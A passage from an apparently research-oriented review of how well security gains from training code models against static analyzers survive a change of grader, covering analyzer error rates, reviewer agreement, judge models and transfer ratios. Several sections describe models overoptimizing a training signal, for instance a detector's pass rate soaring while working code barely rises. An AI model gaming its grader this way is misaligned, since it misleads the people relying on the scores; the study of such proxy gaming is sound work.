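The address `https://example.com@evil.com` passes this check because it begins with the right text. Browsers treat the part before the @ as a user name and open evil.com, so an attacker can make a link to a fraudulent page look like one to a trusted site. An analyzer may accept the regular expression as a sanitizer, but a reviewer can ask which addresses it lets through. When Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found and fixed the problem.

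False alarms can come from code like this:

```python
COMMANDS = {"disk": "df -h | sort", "users": "who | wc -l"}
subprocess.run(COMMANDS[request.args["report"]], shell=True)
```

A rule that flags every variable command passed to a shell would report the second line, even though the visitor can only choose between two fixed commands and nothing they type reaches the shell.

Some of the 210 reports counted as false alarms may be correct, because both tools often reported weaknesses other than the one a task targets, and the reviewers did not check those reports.

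### CodeQL against other labels

Other studies also found that CodeQL misses most flaws in model-written code. Le and colleagues found that it detected 33.58% of the insecure cases in CWEval's labeled tests and classified 56.68% of all cases correctly. Xu, Wu and colleagues annotated 142 model-written Python programs. CodeQL flagged 20 of the 60 vulnerable programs and 41 of the 82 safe ones, so in this sample the flagged programs were less likely to be vulnerable than the unflagged ones. Meta's Insecure Code Detector did better, but its precision was 53%, far below the 96% that Meta measured on its own sample.

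*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an even larger gap in code from GitHub Copilot. In the SecurityEval study, manual review found the targeted weakness in 73.84% of samples, while CodeQL found it in 18.46%. Even if every CodeQL finding was correct, it caught at most a quarter of the flawed samples.

CodeQL can also flag harmless code. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), it caught 97.0% of the vulnerable cases in a labeled benchmark of about 2,740 cases, but it also flagged 68.2% of the harmless ones. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710 harmless cases, so three analyzers can agree and still be wrong. An analyzer's accuracy figure therefore applies only to code like the code it was tested on.

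These error rates determine how much of a real improvement a held-out analyzer can show. If training leaves the rates unchanged,

reported gain = (share of insecure code flagged − share of secure code flagged) × true gain

The last column of the table applies this formula to a model whose share of secure programs truly rises by 20 points.

| Source of the labels | Insecure code flagged by CodeQL | Secure code flagged | Correct verdicts | Reported gain |
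|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 34% | 11% | 68% | 4.6 points |
| Le and colleagues | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% | 3.1 points |
| Xu, Wu and colleagues | 33% | 50% | 43% | −3.3 points |
| *Sifting the Noise* | 97.0% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 5.8 points |

The gain measured with a held-out analyzer can therefore be small even when security has improved a lot. The measured gain will be larger if the model mainly repairs flaws that the analyzer detects well. With the training analyzer, the measured gain can exceed the true gain, because training changes that analyzer's error rates.

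*Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (Peng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports the widest disagreement between tools. Four analyzers checked 3,700 Python and C programs written by five open models. CodeQL flagged three programs (0.1%), Bandit 1.2%, Semgrep 2.4% and Flawfinder 30.5%. Flawfinder reads only C and looks for functions that programmers often misuse, so its total may mostly reflect how common those functions are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same programs against nine security rules and found a violation in 68.8%. It found a missing authorization check in 536 programs. No analyzer reported that weakness in any of them, though some may have flagged the same programs for other reasons.

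Peng and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as the standard, but they reviewed only 36 programs by hand, in a pilot. So their study shows how much the tools disagree, not how many flaws each one misses. CodeQL's total of three findings also looks suspiciously low, since CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, which used some of the same tasks. The difference is probably due partly to how the two studies ran CodeQL and counted its findings.

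### How often reviewers agree

These comparisons mostly treat the human labels as correct. Lunghi and colleagues tested that assumption when they validated the judge model for RiskyPy. Two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, independently labeled the same 50 programs. Both used the judge's definition, under which a program is secure if it has no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. The published figures imply these counts:

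| | Second engineer: secure | Second engineer: insecure |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: secure | 15 | 15 |
| First engineer: insecure | 2 | 18 |

They agreed on 33 programs, or 66%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each engineer assigned the same number of each label at random. The first engineer called 60% of the programs secure and the second called 34% secure, so p_e = 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.468. With p_o = 0.66, κ = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.361. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.361 is "fair", two steps below "substantial".

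κ can also be low when reviewers rarely disagree. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that it falls when one label dominates, which is normal in security work. Suppose two reviewers each flag five programs in 100 and have two of those in common. They agree on 94 programs, but κ is only 0.37, about the same as for the two engineers. Studies should therefore publish the counts along with κ.

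The engineers differed mainly in strictness. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the first accepted the program and the second rejected it. The first judged 60% of the programs secure and the second 34%, so the choice of engineer could change a study's result by 26 points. That is more than twice the gain that Steering gave DeepSeek on RiskyPy.

The disagreement matters less when comparing two models, because an engineer who reviews both applies the same strict standard to each and lowers both scores. The reviewer's errors still shrink the measured difference, by the same formula as for an analyzer. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the insecure programs and 10% of the secure ones would measure a true 20-point gain as 14 points. CodeQL did much worse than this in all four comparisons. The model was also never trained to satisfy the reviewer, so there is less reason to expect the reviewer's error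 rates to change with training.

Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more often, with a κ of 0.94, or about three disagreements over the 108 programs that both read. It is unclear whether this κ is from before or after they discussed their disagreements, and only one reviewer read each of the other 972 programs. Their question was also easier, because it named a single weakness. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students answered an even narrower question, whether a tool's finding matched a known vulnerability, and agreed on all 50 findings.

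Asking reviewers a narrow question makes it harder to tell whether training generalizes. A program that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers labeled secure may contain other weaknesses, so a model that swapped one flaw for another would appear to have improved.

### Judge models in place of reviewers

Language models can label thousands of programs, so many studies use them instead of people. The model that Lunghi and colleagues validated as a judge matched the two engineers' verdicts on 74% and 72% of the programs, while the engineers agreed with each other on 66%, or 33 programs. Exceeding the engineers' agreement rate is easier than it seems, because any verdict on a program they dispute matches one of them. A model that matched only 25 of their 33 shared verdicts would still have averaged 67% agreement with the two engineers. The actual model matched 28 and contradicted both engineers on the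 other five.

Automated judges of code security vary widely in accuracy. Xu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to classify code as safe or unsafe. It matched the labels on 83.8% of their 142 annotated programs, compared with 43.0% for CodeQL. Their annotation process included a cross-check with three language models, which may have favored Qwen3-0.6B because it is also a language model.

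Much stronger models did worse without such training. On 800 programs from the CyberNative dataset, GPT-5.5 matched the labels 57.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 63.1%, while the small judge reached 95.5%. GPT-5.5 caught most of the vulnerable programs but also rejected 305 of the 400 labeled safe. Some of the rejected programs may have flaws that the labels don't cover. If so, the small judge did better partly because it learned the dataset's labeling criteria.

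A judge is more accurate when it can see what happened during an attack. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same cases in two forms. It was right 61% of the time when it read the source code and 88% of the time, at about half the cost, when it read a record of one attack. The record is easier to judge because the model only has to recognize whether that attack worked, rather than imagine every way someone might attack the program.

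*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* recommends checking judge models against analyzers, tests and manual verification before relying on them. Given the error rates above, agreement with an analyzer should count least.

### Agreed definitions, blinding and exploits

Reviewers need to decide in advance what counts as a vulnerability. For the lookup page in the first section, they would have to decide whether any visitor may read a user's record. A study can ask them separately about each of several weakness classes, including some that the training left out, and then about anything else an attacker could exploit. This keeps the question precise without limiting it to a single weakness.

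The instructions reviewers receive also affect how much they find. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) had 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, review a code change. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist matched the vulnerabilities in the change. A list of weakness classes might therefore make reviewers more consistent without helping them find more.

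Reviewers should not know which model wrote a program, because they may expect fewer flaws from a model trained for security. Models trained with DiSCo write a note about a likely weakness before the program, and PurpCode's models write a security analysis, so either would reveal the training even if the model's name were hidden. Researchers can remove this text, mix the programs from the models being compared and withhold the analyzer's findings. The same precaution makes sense for judge models, but the prompt Peng and colleagues gave their judge included the name of the model that wrote the code.

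A working exploit can settle a disagreement between reviewers that discussion can't. In the redirect example, one request with the address `https://example.com@evil.com` shows that the check fails. If the stricter engineer could demonstrate a working attack on some of the 15 programs that only the other engineer accepted, those programs would no longer be in dispute. A failed attack would not prove a program secure, because a different attack might work.

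### No human review before and after training

No published study appears to have had people review a model's programs before and after training against an analyzer. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) and *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) compare code before and after fine-tuning, but both take their security scores from CodeQL. The manual inspections in the model-editing study and in the audit by Dai and colleagues checked the graders' accuracy, not whether people found the trained models' code more secure.

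Human review is uncommon in the wider field as well. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine papers on secure or high-quality code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Five included some manual inspection but rarely explained how human and tool verdicts differed. In one, people reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones. That procedure can't reveal flaws that both tools missed, and training a model against those tools doesn't reward it for fixing such flaws.

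The missing study would not have to be very large. With a perfect reviewer, researchers would need about 80 programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of secure programs from 60% to 80%. With the reviewer described above, who rejects 80% of insecure programs and 10% of secure ones, they would need about 170 from each model, all for different tasks. Firouzi and Ghafari's first reviewer read more than three times as many programs in total, although they came from only 108 tasks.

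## How much of the gain survives a change of grader

Without a human review, the best evidence comes from studies that graded a model's code with something other than the signal it learned from. The table compares the main cases. The signal is what the model trained on or received as feedback, and each gain is the percentage-point rise in the share of programs a grader accepted.

| Method and model | Signal | Gain by the signal | Held-out grader | Gain by that grader | CWEs held out | Broken programs fail |
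|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec, CodeLlama-7B | Insecure Code Detector | 26.0 | None | – | No | No |
| REAL, 3B | REAL's detector | 49.4 | Security tests | At least 10.7 | No | Yes |
| REAL, 7B | REAL's detector | 50.6 | Security tests | At least 27.2 | No | Yes |
| PurpCode, 14B | CodeGuru | 11.7 | CodeQL; CWEval | 58.8; 4.0 | No | On CWEval only |
| SecCoderX, Qwen 7B | Learned detector | Not reported | Insecure Code Detector; CWEval's security tests | 7.9; 5.1 | No | In a separate score |
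| SafeCoder, four models | CodeQL, for part of the data | 25.3 on trained CWEs, 1.6 on held-out ones | None | – | Yes | No |
| DiSCo, StarCoder2-7B | CodeQL and Bandit | 44.9 with all CWEs, 39.7 without the tested ones | None | – | Yes | No |
| PromSec, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Bandit | 9.3 | Bearer | 8.8 | No | No |
| Steering, DeepSeek | Semgrep | 47.0 | Judge model | 11.9 | No | Yes |
| CodeQL feedback, GPT-5.4-mini | CodeQL | 5.0 | Functional and security tests | 6.7 | No | In the tests only |
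| FALCON feedback, GPT-5.4-mini | FALCON | 33.3 | Functional and security tests | 25.2 | No | In the tests only |

None of these cases changed both the grader and the weakness classes between training and evaluation. SafeCoder and DiSCo changed the classes but kept the analyzers, ProSec's own evaluation changed neither, and the rest changed only the grader. Yao and colleagues measured REAL's first gain, and Le and colleagues measured the second.

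### The transfer ratio

Where a study publishes both gains, dividing one by the other gives a rough measure of how much survived:

transfer ratio = gain under the independent grader / gain under the training or guiding signal

A ratio of 1 means the two gains are equal, and a negative ratio means the code got worse by the independent measure while the signal improved. Steering's ratio is 11.9/47.0, or 0.25. In Le and colleagues' repair loops, the ratio is 0.76 with FALCON's feedback and 1.3 with CodeQL's. It is 0 when a language model reads the code and −0.14 when a language model writes the security tests.

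The ratio of two gains measures how much survives a change of grader only if both graders judged the same tasks. PurpCode's gain on CodeLMSec is 5.0 times its gain on CyberSecEval, and its gain on CWEval is 0.34 times its gain on CyberSecEval. Both comparisons change the benchmark along with the grader, so neither ratio isolates the grader's effect.

Even on the same tasks, a point on one scale is not worth a point on the other. The results that Lunghi and colleagues published for DeepSeek on RiskyPy make this clear, because they include Self-Refine, which used no analyzer:

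| Method | Gain in programs that work and have no findings | Gain in programs that work and are secure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | 43.8 | 13.7 | 0.31 |
| Steering | 47.0 | 11.9 | 0.25 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 48.4 | 9.1 | 0.19 |
| Comment | 12.3 | −6.8 | −0.55 |
| Self-Refine | 16.4 | 11.0 | 0.67 |

Self-Refine was not aimed at satisfying an analyzer, but its ratio is still below 1. The perfect programmer imagined earlier, who removes every finding and every flagged flaw, would gain 86 points by the analyzers' measure and 41 by the judge's, a ratio of 0.48. Steering's 0.25 should therefore be compared with 0.48 instead of 1, which makes it about half of what perfect repair would have achieved. Self-Refine can exceed 0.48 because it left many false alarms alone, while the perfect programmer would also rewrite flagged programs that were already secure.

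The ratio of 1.3 for CodeQL's feedback is imprecise because it comes from eight programs divided by six. If chance had moved each count by two, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 2.5. The ratio is above 1 even though the loop revised only programs that CodeQL had flagged. Six of those ended without findings, so at least two of the eight that came to pass the hidden tests must still have had a finding. Either CodeQL was wrong about them or it had found a weakness that the tests don't cover.

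### A ratio on a single scale

A better comparison keeps the grader fixed, changes the training signal, and measures how close the model comes to the score of one trained on the grader itself. Yao and colleagues published the numbers needed to do this in one direction, training on security tests and grading with REAL's detector. They also trained a model on functional tests alone, which makes it possible to separate out the effect of learning to write working code.

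On SecCodePLT+, the detector accepted 34.8% of the programs from the 7B model trained only for function, 47.0% from the one whose reward included security tests, and 82.9% from the one trained against the detector. The security tests therefore produced a gain of 12.2 points where direct training produced 48.2, a ratio of 0.25. The same calculation for all three model sizes gives:

| Model | SecCodePLT+ (17 CWEs) | SafeSQL (SQL injection) |
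|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 3B | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 7B | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The ratios hardly vary with model size but vary a great deal with the weakness. About nine-tenths of the possible gain transferred for SQL injection, and between a quarter and a third for the wider set. The detector's false alarms probably cause some of the shortfall on SecCodePLT+, but the difference is still the clearest sign in the training experiments that transfer depends on whether a weakness has one standard repair that every grader accepts.

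### Coverage, repairs and model strength

Repairing the flaws an analyzer flags can explain only part of a gain if the analyzer misses most insecure programs. On SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek wrote about 215 working but insecure programs in three unguided runs, and Semgrep and Bandit flagged about nine of them. Repairing all nine would have raised the share of secure working programs by 2.1 points, but steering raised it by 3.3 points, or 14 programs. At least five of those programs must therefore have improved for another reason, most likely variation between runs. The gain was also not statistically significant, so the ratio of 3.3 between it and the one-point gain under the analyzers would be meaningless.

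A short repair helps only if the model carries it out properly. Lunghi and colleagues recorded what happened each time a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering. In some cases, the unguided program worked but was insecure, while the guided one worked and no longer triggered the rule. Among these cases, the guided program was secure in 64 of 92 for DeepSeek, 15 of 35 for the larger Qwen model and one of ten for the smaller. The models ranked in the same order on the rule for replacing the XML parser, with 30 of 40, nine of 26 and none of seven secure. The Qwen models can swap a parser, so many of their failures probably come from other weaknesses that stayed in the program.

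The training experiments don't show whether larger models transfer better. REAL's ratio can only be given as a range, because the untrained models' scores on the hidden tests could be anywhere from zero to the share of programs that worked. If the two teams' runs are comparable, the ratio is between 0.22 and 0.78 for the 3B model and between 0.54 and 1.13 for the 7B model. These ranges overlap, and both include gains from writing more working code. With SecCoderX, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found a larger gain on CWEval's security tests for their 3B Qwen model (9.2 points) than for the 7B one (5.1 points).

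### When the optimization stops and what else it rewards

The length of the optimization matters too. Le and colleagues published results by programming language for every round of their repair loops. With security tests written by a language model as feedback, the number of CWEval tasks solved, summed across languages, was 73, 75, 77, 73 and 71 over five rounds. The loop therefore shows a small gain if stopped after the third round, but a small loss if stopped after the fifth. These changes amount to a few programs and may be due to chance, but a rise followed by a fall is what would be expected from overoptimization. Five rounds is also very few compared with the 400 attempts per task in the REAL training runs, where the 3B model's security eventually fell.

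The ratio also depends on whether the training signal and the grader require working code. When Yao and colleagues trained the 3B model against the detector alone, the detector's pass rate rose from 34% to 90%, but the number of test tasks with a program that both worked and passed the detector rose only from 18 to 20 out of 164. Adding the functional reward brought that number to 99.

A grader that doesn't check whether programs still work can hide the fact that they are broken. PromSec broke many of the programs, yet its ratio from Bandit to Bearer with GPT-3.5 Turbo is 0.95, which looks like almost complete transfer.

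The published cases differ in all these respects at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. DeepSeek had a newer model, short repairs and a benchmark full of findings. REAL's 3B model had a crude reward, long training and a mixture of weaknesses.

### A pilot with no findings to reduce

A study can also leave no room for a gain. *SecureCodeRL* describes a small pilot in which the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with PPO on competitive programming problems. The reward was

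R = 0.6·R_func + 0.4·R_sec

where R_func gives partial credit for programs that parse, run, print something or pass some of the tests, and R_sec falls when Bandit reports a finding. The evaluation gave 20 prompts to each of four versions of the model, including one that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Bandit found nothing in any of the 80 programs.

The security score was therefore 1 every time, so every program received the same 0.4 for security. If this happened throughout training, the security term had no effect on what the model learned, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't favor one program over another. The score may have been close to constant in training. In the project's earlier benchmark on the same kind of problem, between 96% and almost 100% of programs from three larger models were clean. Programs that read numbers and print an answer seldom need to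 query a database or store a password.

Many of the clean results also came from code that could not run. Only 45% of the fine-tuned model's programs were valid Python, and for one of the PPO versions the figure was 15%. Bandit can't parse an invalid file, so it reports no findings for it. Zero findings in 20 programs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Counting only the fine-tuned model's nine valid programs raises that limit to 28%.

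*SecureCodeRL* presents these results as a test of the pipeline and of partial credit, not as evidence of better security. It calls for at least a few hundred prompts, confidence intervals, runs with and without the security term, and more analyzers. Running the analyzer on the untrained model's code before training would also have helped, and it takes little work. If the analyzer reports almost no findings on the chosen tasks, the researchers need different tasks.

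### What 164 tasks can show

Larger studies can still be too small for the differences they discuss. The 95% margin of error for a pass rate p measured on n independent tasks is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For REAL's 7B model, with p = 0.83 and n = 164, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 77% and 89%. That is precise enough to establish a rise from 39%, but not to rank REAL's 3B model, at 85%, above the 7B one.

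Comparing two models on the same tasks can be more precise than testing them on separate tasks, depending on how many tasks they disagree on. Suppose one model passes 136 of the 164 tasks and another passes 128, a difference of 4.9 points. If they disagree on only eight tasks, all passed by the first model, the margin is about 3 points. If they disagree on 40, with 24 in favor of the first and 16 in favor of the second, the margin is about 7.5 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. Few of the training studies publish these counts. With separate tasks for each model, detecting a rise from 78% to 83% four times out of five would take nearly 1,000 tasks per model.

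Liu and colleagues tested PurpCode on CWEval's Python tasks, where a single score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 20 points. PurpCode's gains of 4 and 8 points are too small to show whether its training transferred to these tasks.

Extra samples from the same tasks add less information than they seem to. Firouzi and Ghafari had ten programs for each of 108 tasks. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those 1,080 programs give about as much information as 196 independent ones. Training with several random seeds, as Le and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on chance during training, but it doesn't widen the range of weaknesses that 164 tasks represent.

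### A crossed experiment

To separate general habits from one tool's rules, researchers could start with one base model and three analyzers, such as Bandit, CodeGuru and CodeQL. They would train one model against each analyzer and a fourth on functional tests alone, then run all three analyzers on every model's programs. Each analyzer would be the training signal for one model and a held-out grader for the others, so researchers could compute the single-scale ratio in both directions between any two analyzers. They could also see whether CodeQL is just harder to satisfy than Bandit or whether training against Bandit fails to teach what CodeQL checks.

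For each pair of analyzers, the researchers would separately count findings from rules that have no counterpart in the training analyzer. CodeGuru and CodeQL are a promising pair because their most common findings overlap little. The researchers would need to exclude rules unrelated to security, such as CodeQL's rule about unused variables, because otherwise a model that writes tidier code would appear more secure.

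The researchers would train a second set of four models without any injection weaknesses. They would have to remove the injection tasks as well as switch off the injection rules, because the SafeSQL runs showed that a functional reward alone can teach a model to write unsafe queries. They would also have to remove any examples that contain injection repairs under another label.

With three random seeds, this comes to 24 training runs. Le and colleagues did 36 to compare six rewards across two model sizes and three seeds, so an academic team could run this experiment.

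For each comparison, the main score would be the share of all tasks for which the model wrote a working program with no security findings. The researchers should also compare security on the tasks where both models wrote working programs. Otherwise, a model that fails the difficult tasks could look more secure because only its programs for easy tasks remain. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each program would then read a random sample of the working programs, including those that no analyzer flagged.

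Earlier studies have run parts of this experiment. Le and colleagues compared several signals under one held-out grader that requires working code, but they had no model trained for function alone. Yao and colleagues had that control and two security signals, but graded security only with the detector. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the security term and used two held-out graders. Liu and colleagues also used several graders, but mostly on different tasks. Saqib and colleagues removed the tested CWEs from training, but they selected them by CWE number and graded with the same analyzers. Lunghi and colleagues counted broken programs as failures and had two engineers check the judge. Firouzi and Ghafari collected human labels for every program. Neither of these last two studies trained a model.

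None of these studies counted the findings that only the held-out tool can make, held out a whole family of weaknesses, or had reviewers blindly compare code from trained and untrained models. The easiest addition would be to run SecCodePLT+'s security tests on two models from Yao and colleagues, one trained for function alone and the other trained on security tests. Together with the scores that Le and colleagues published for REAL, the results would give a first estimate of how much of the gain from training against a static detector carries over to real attacks, although a proper comparison would use the same training algorithm for all three models.
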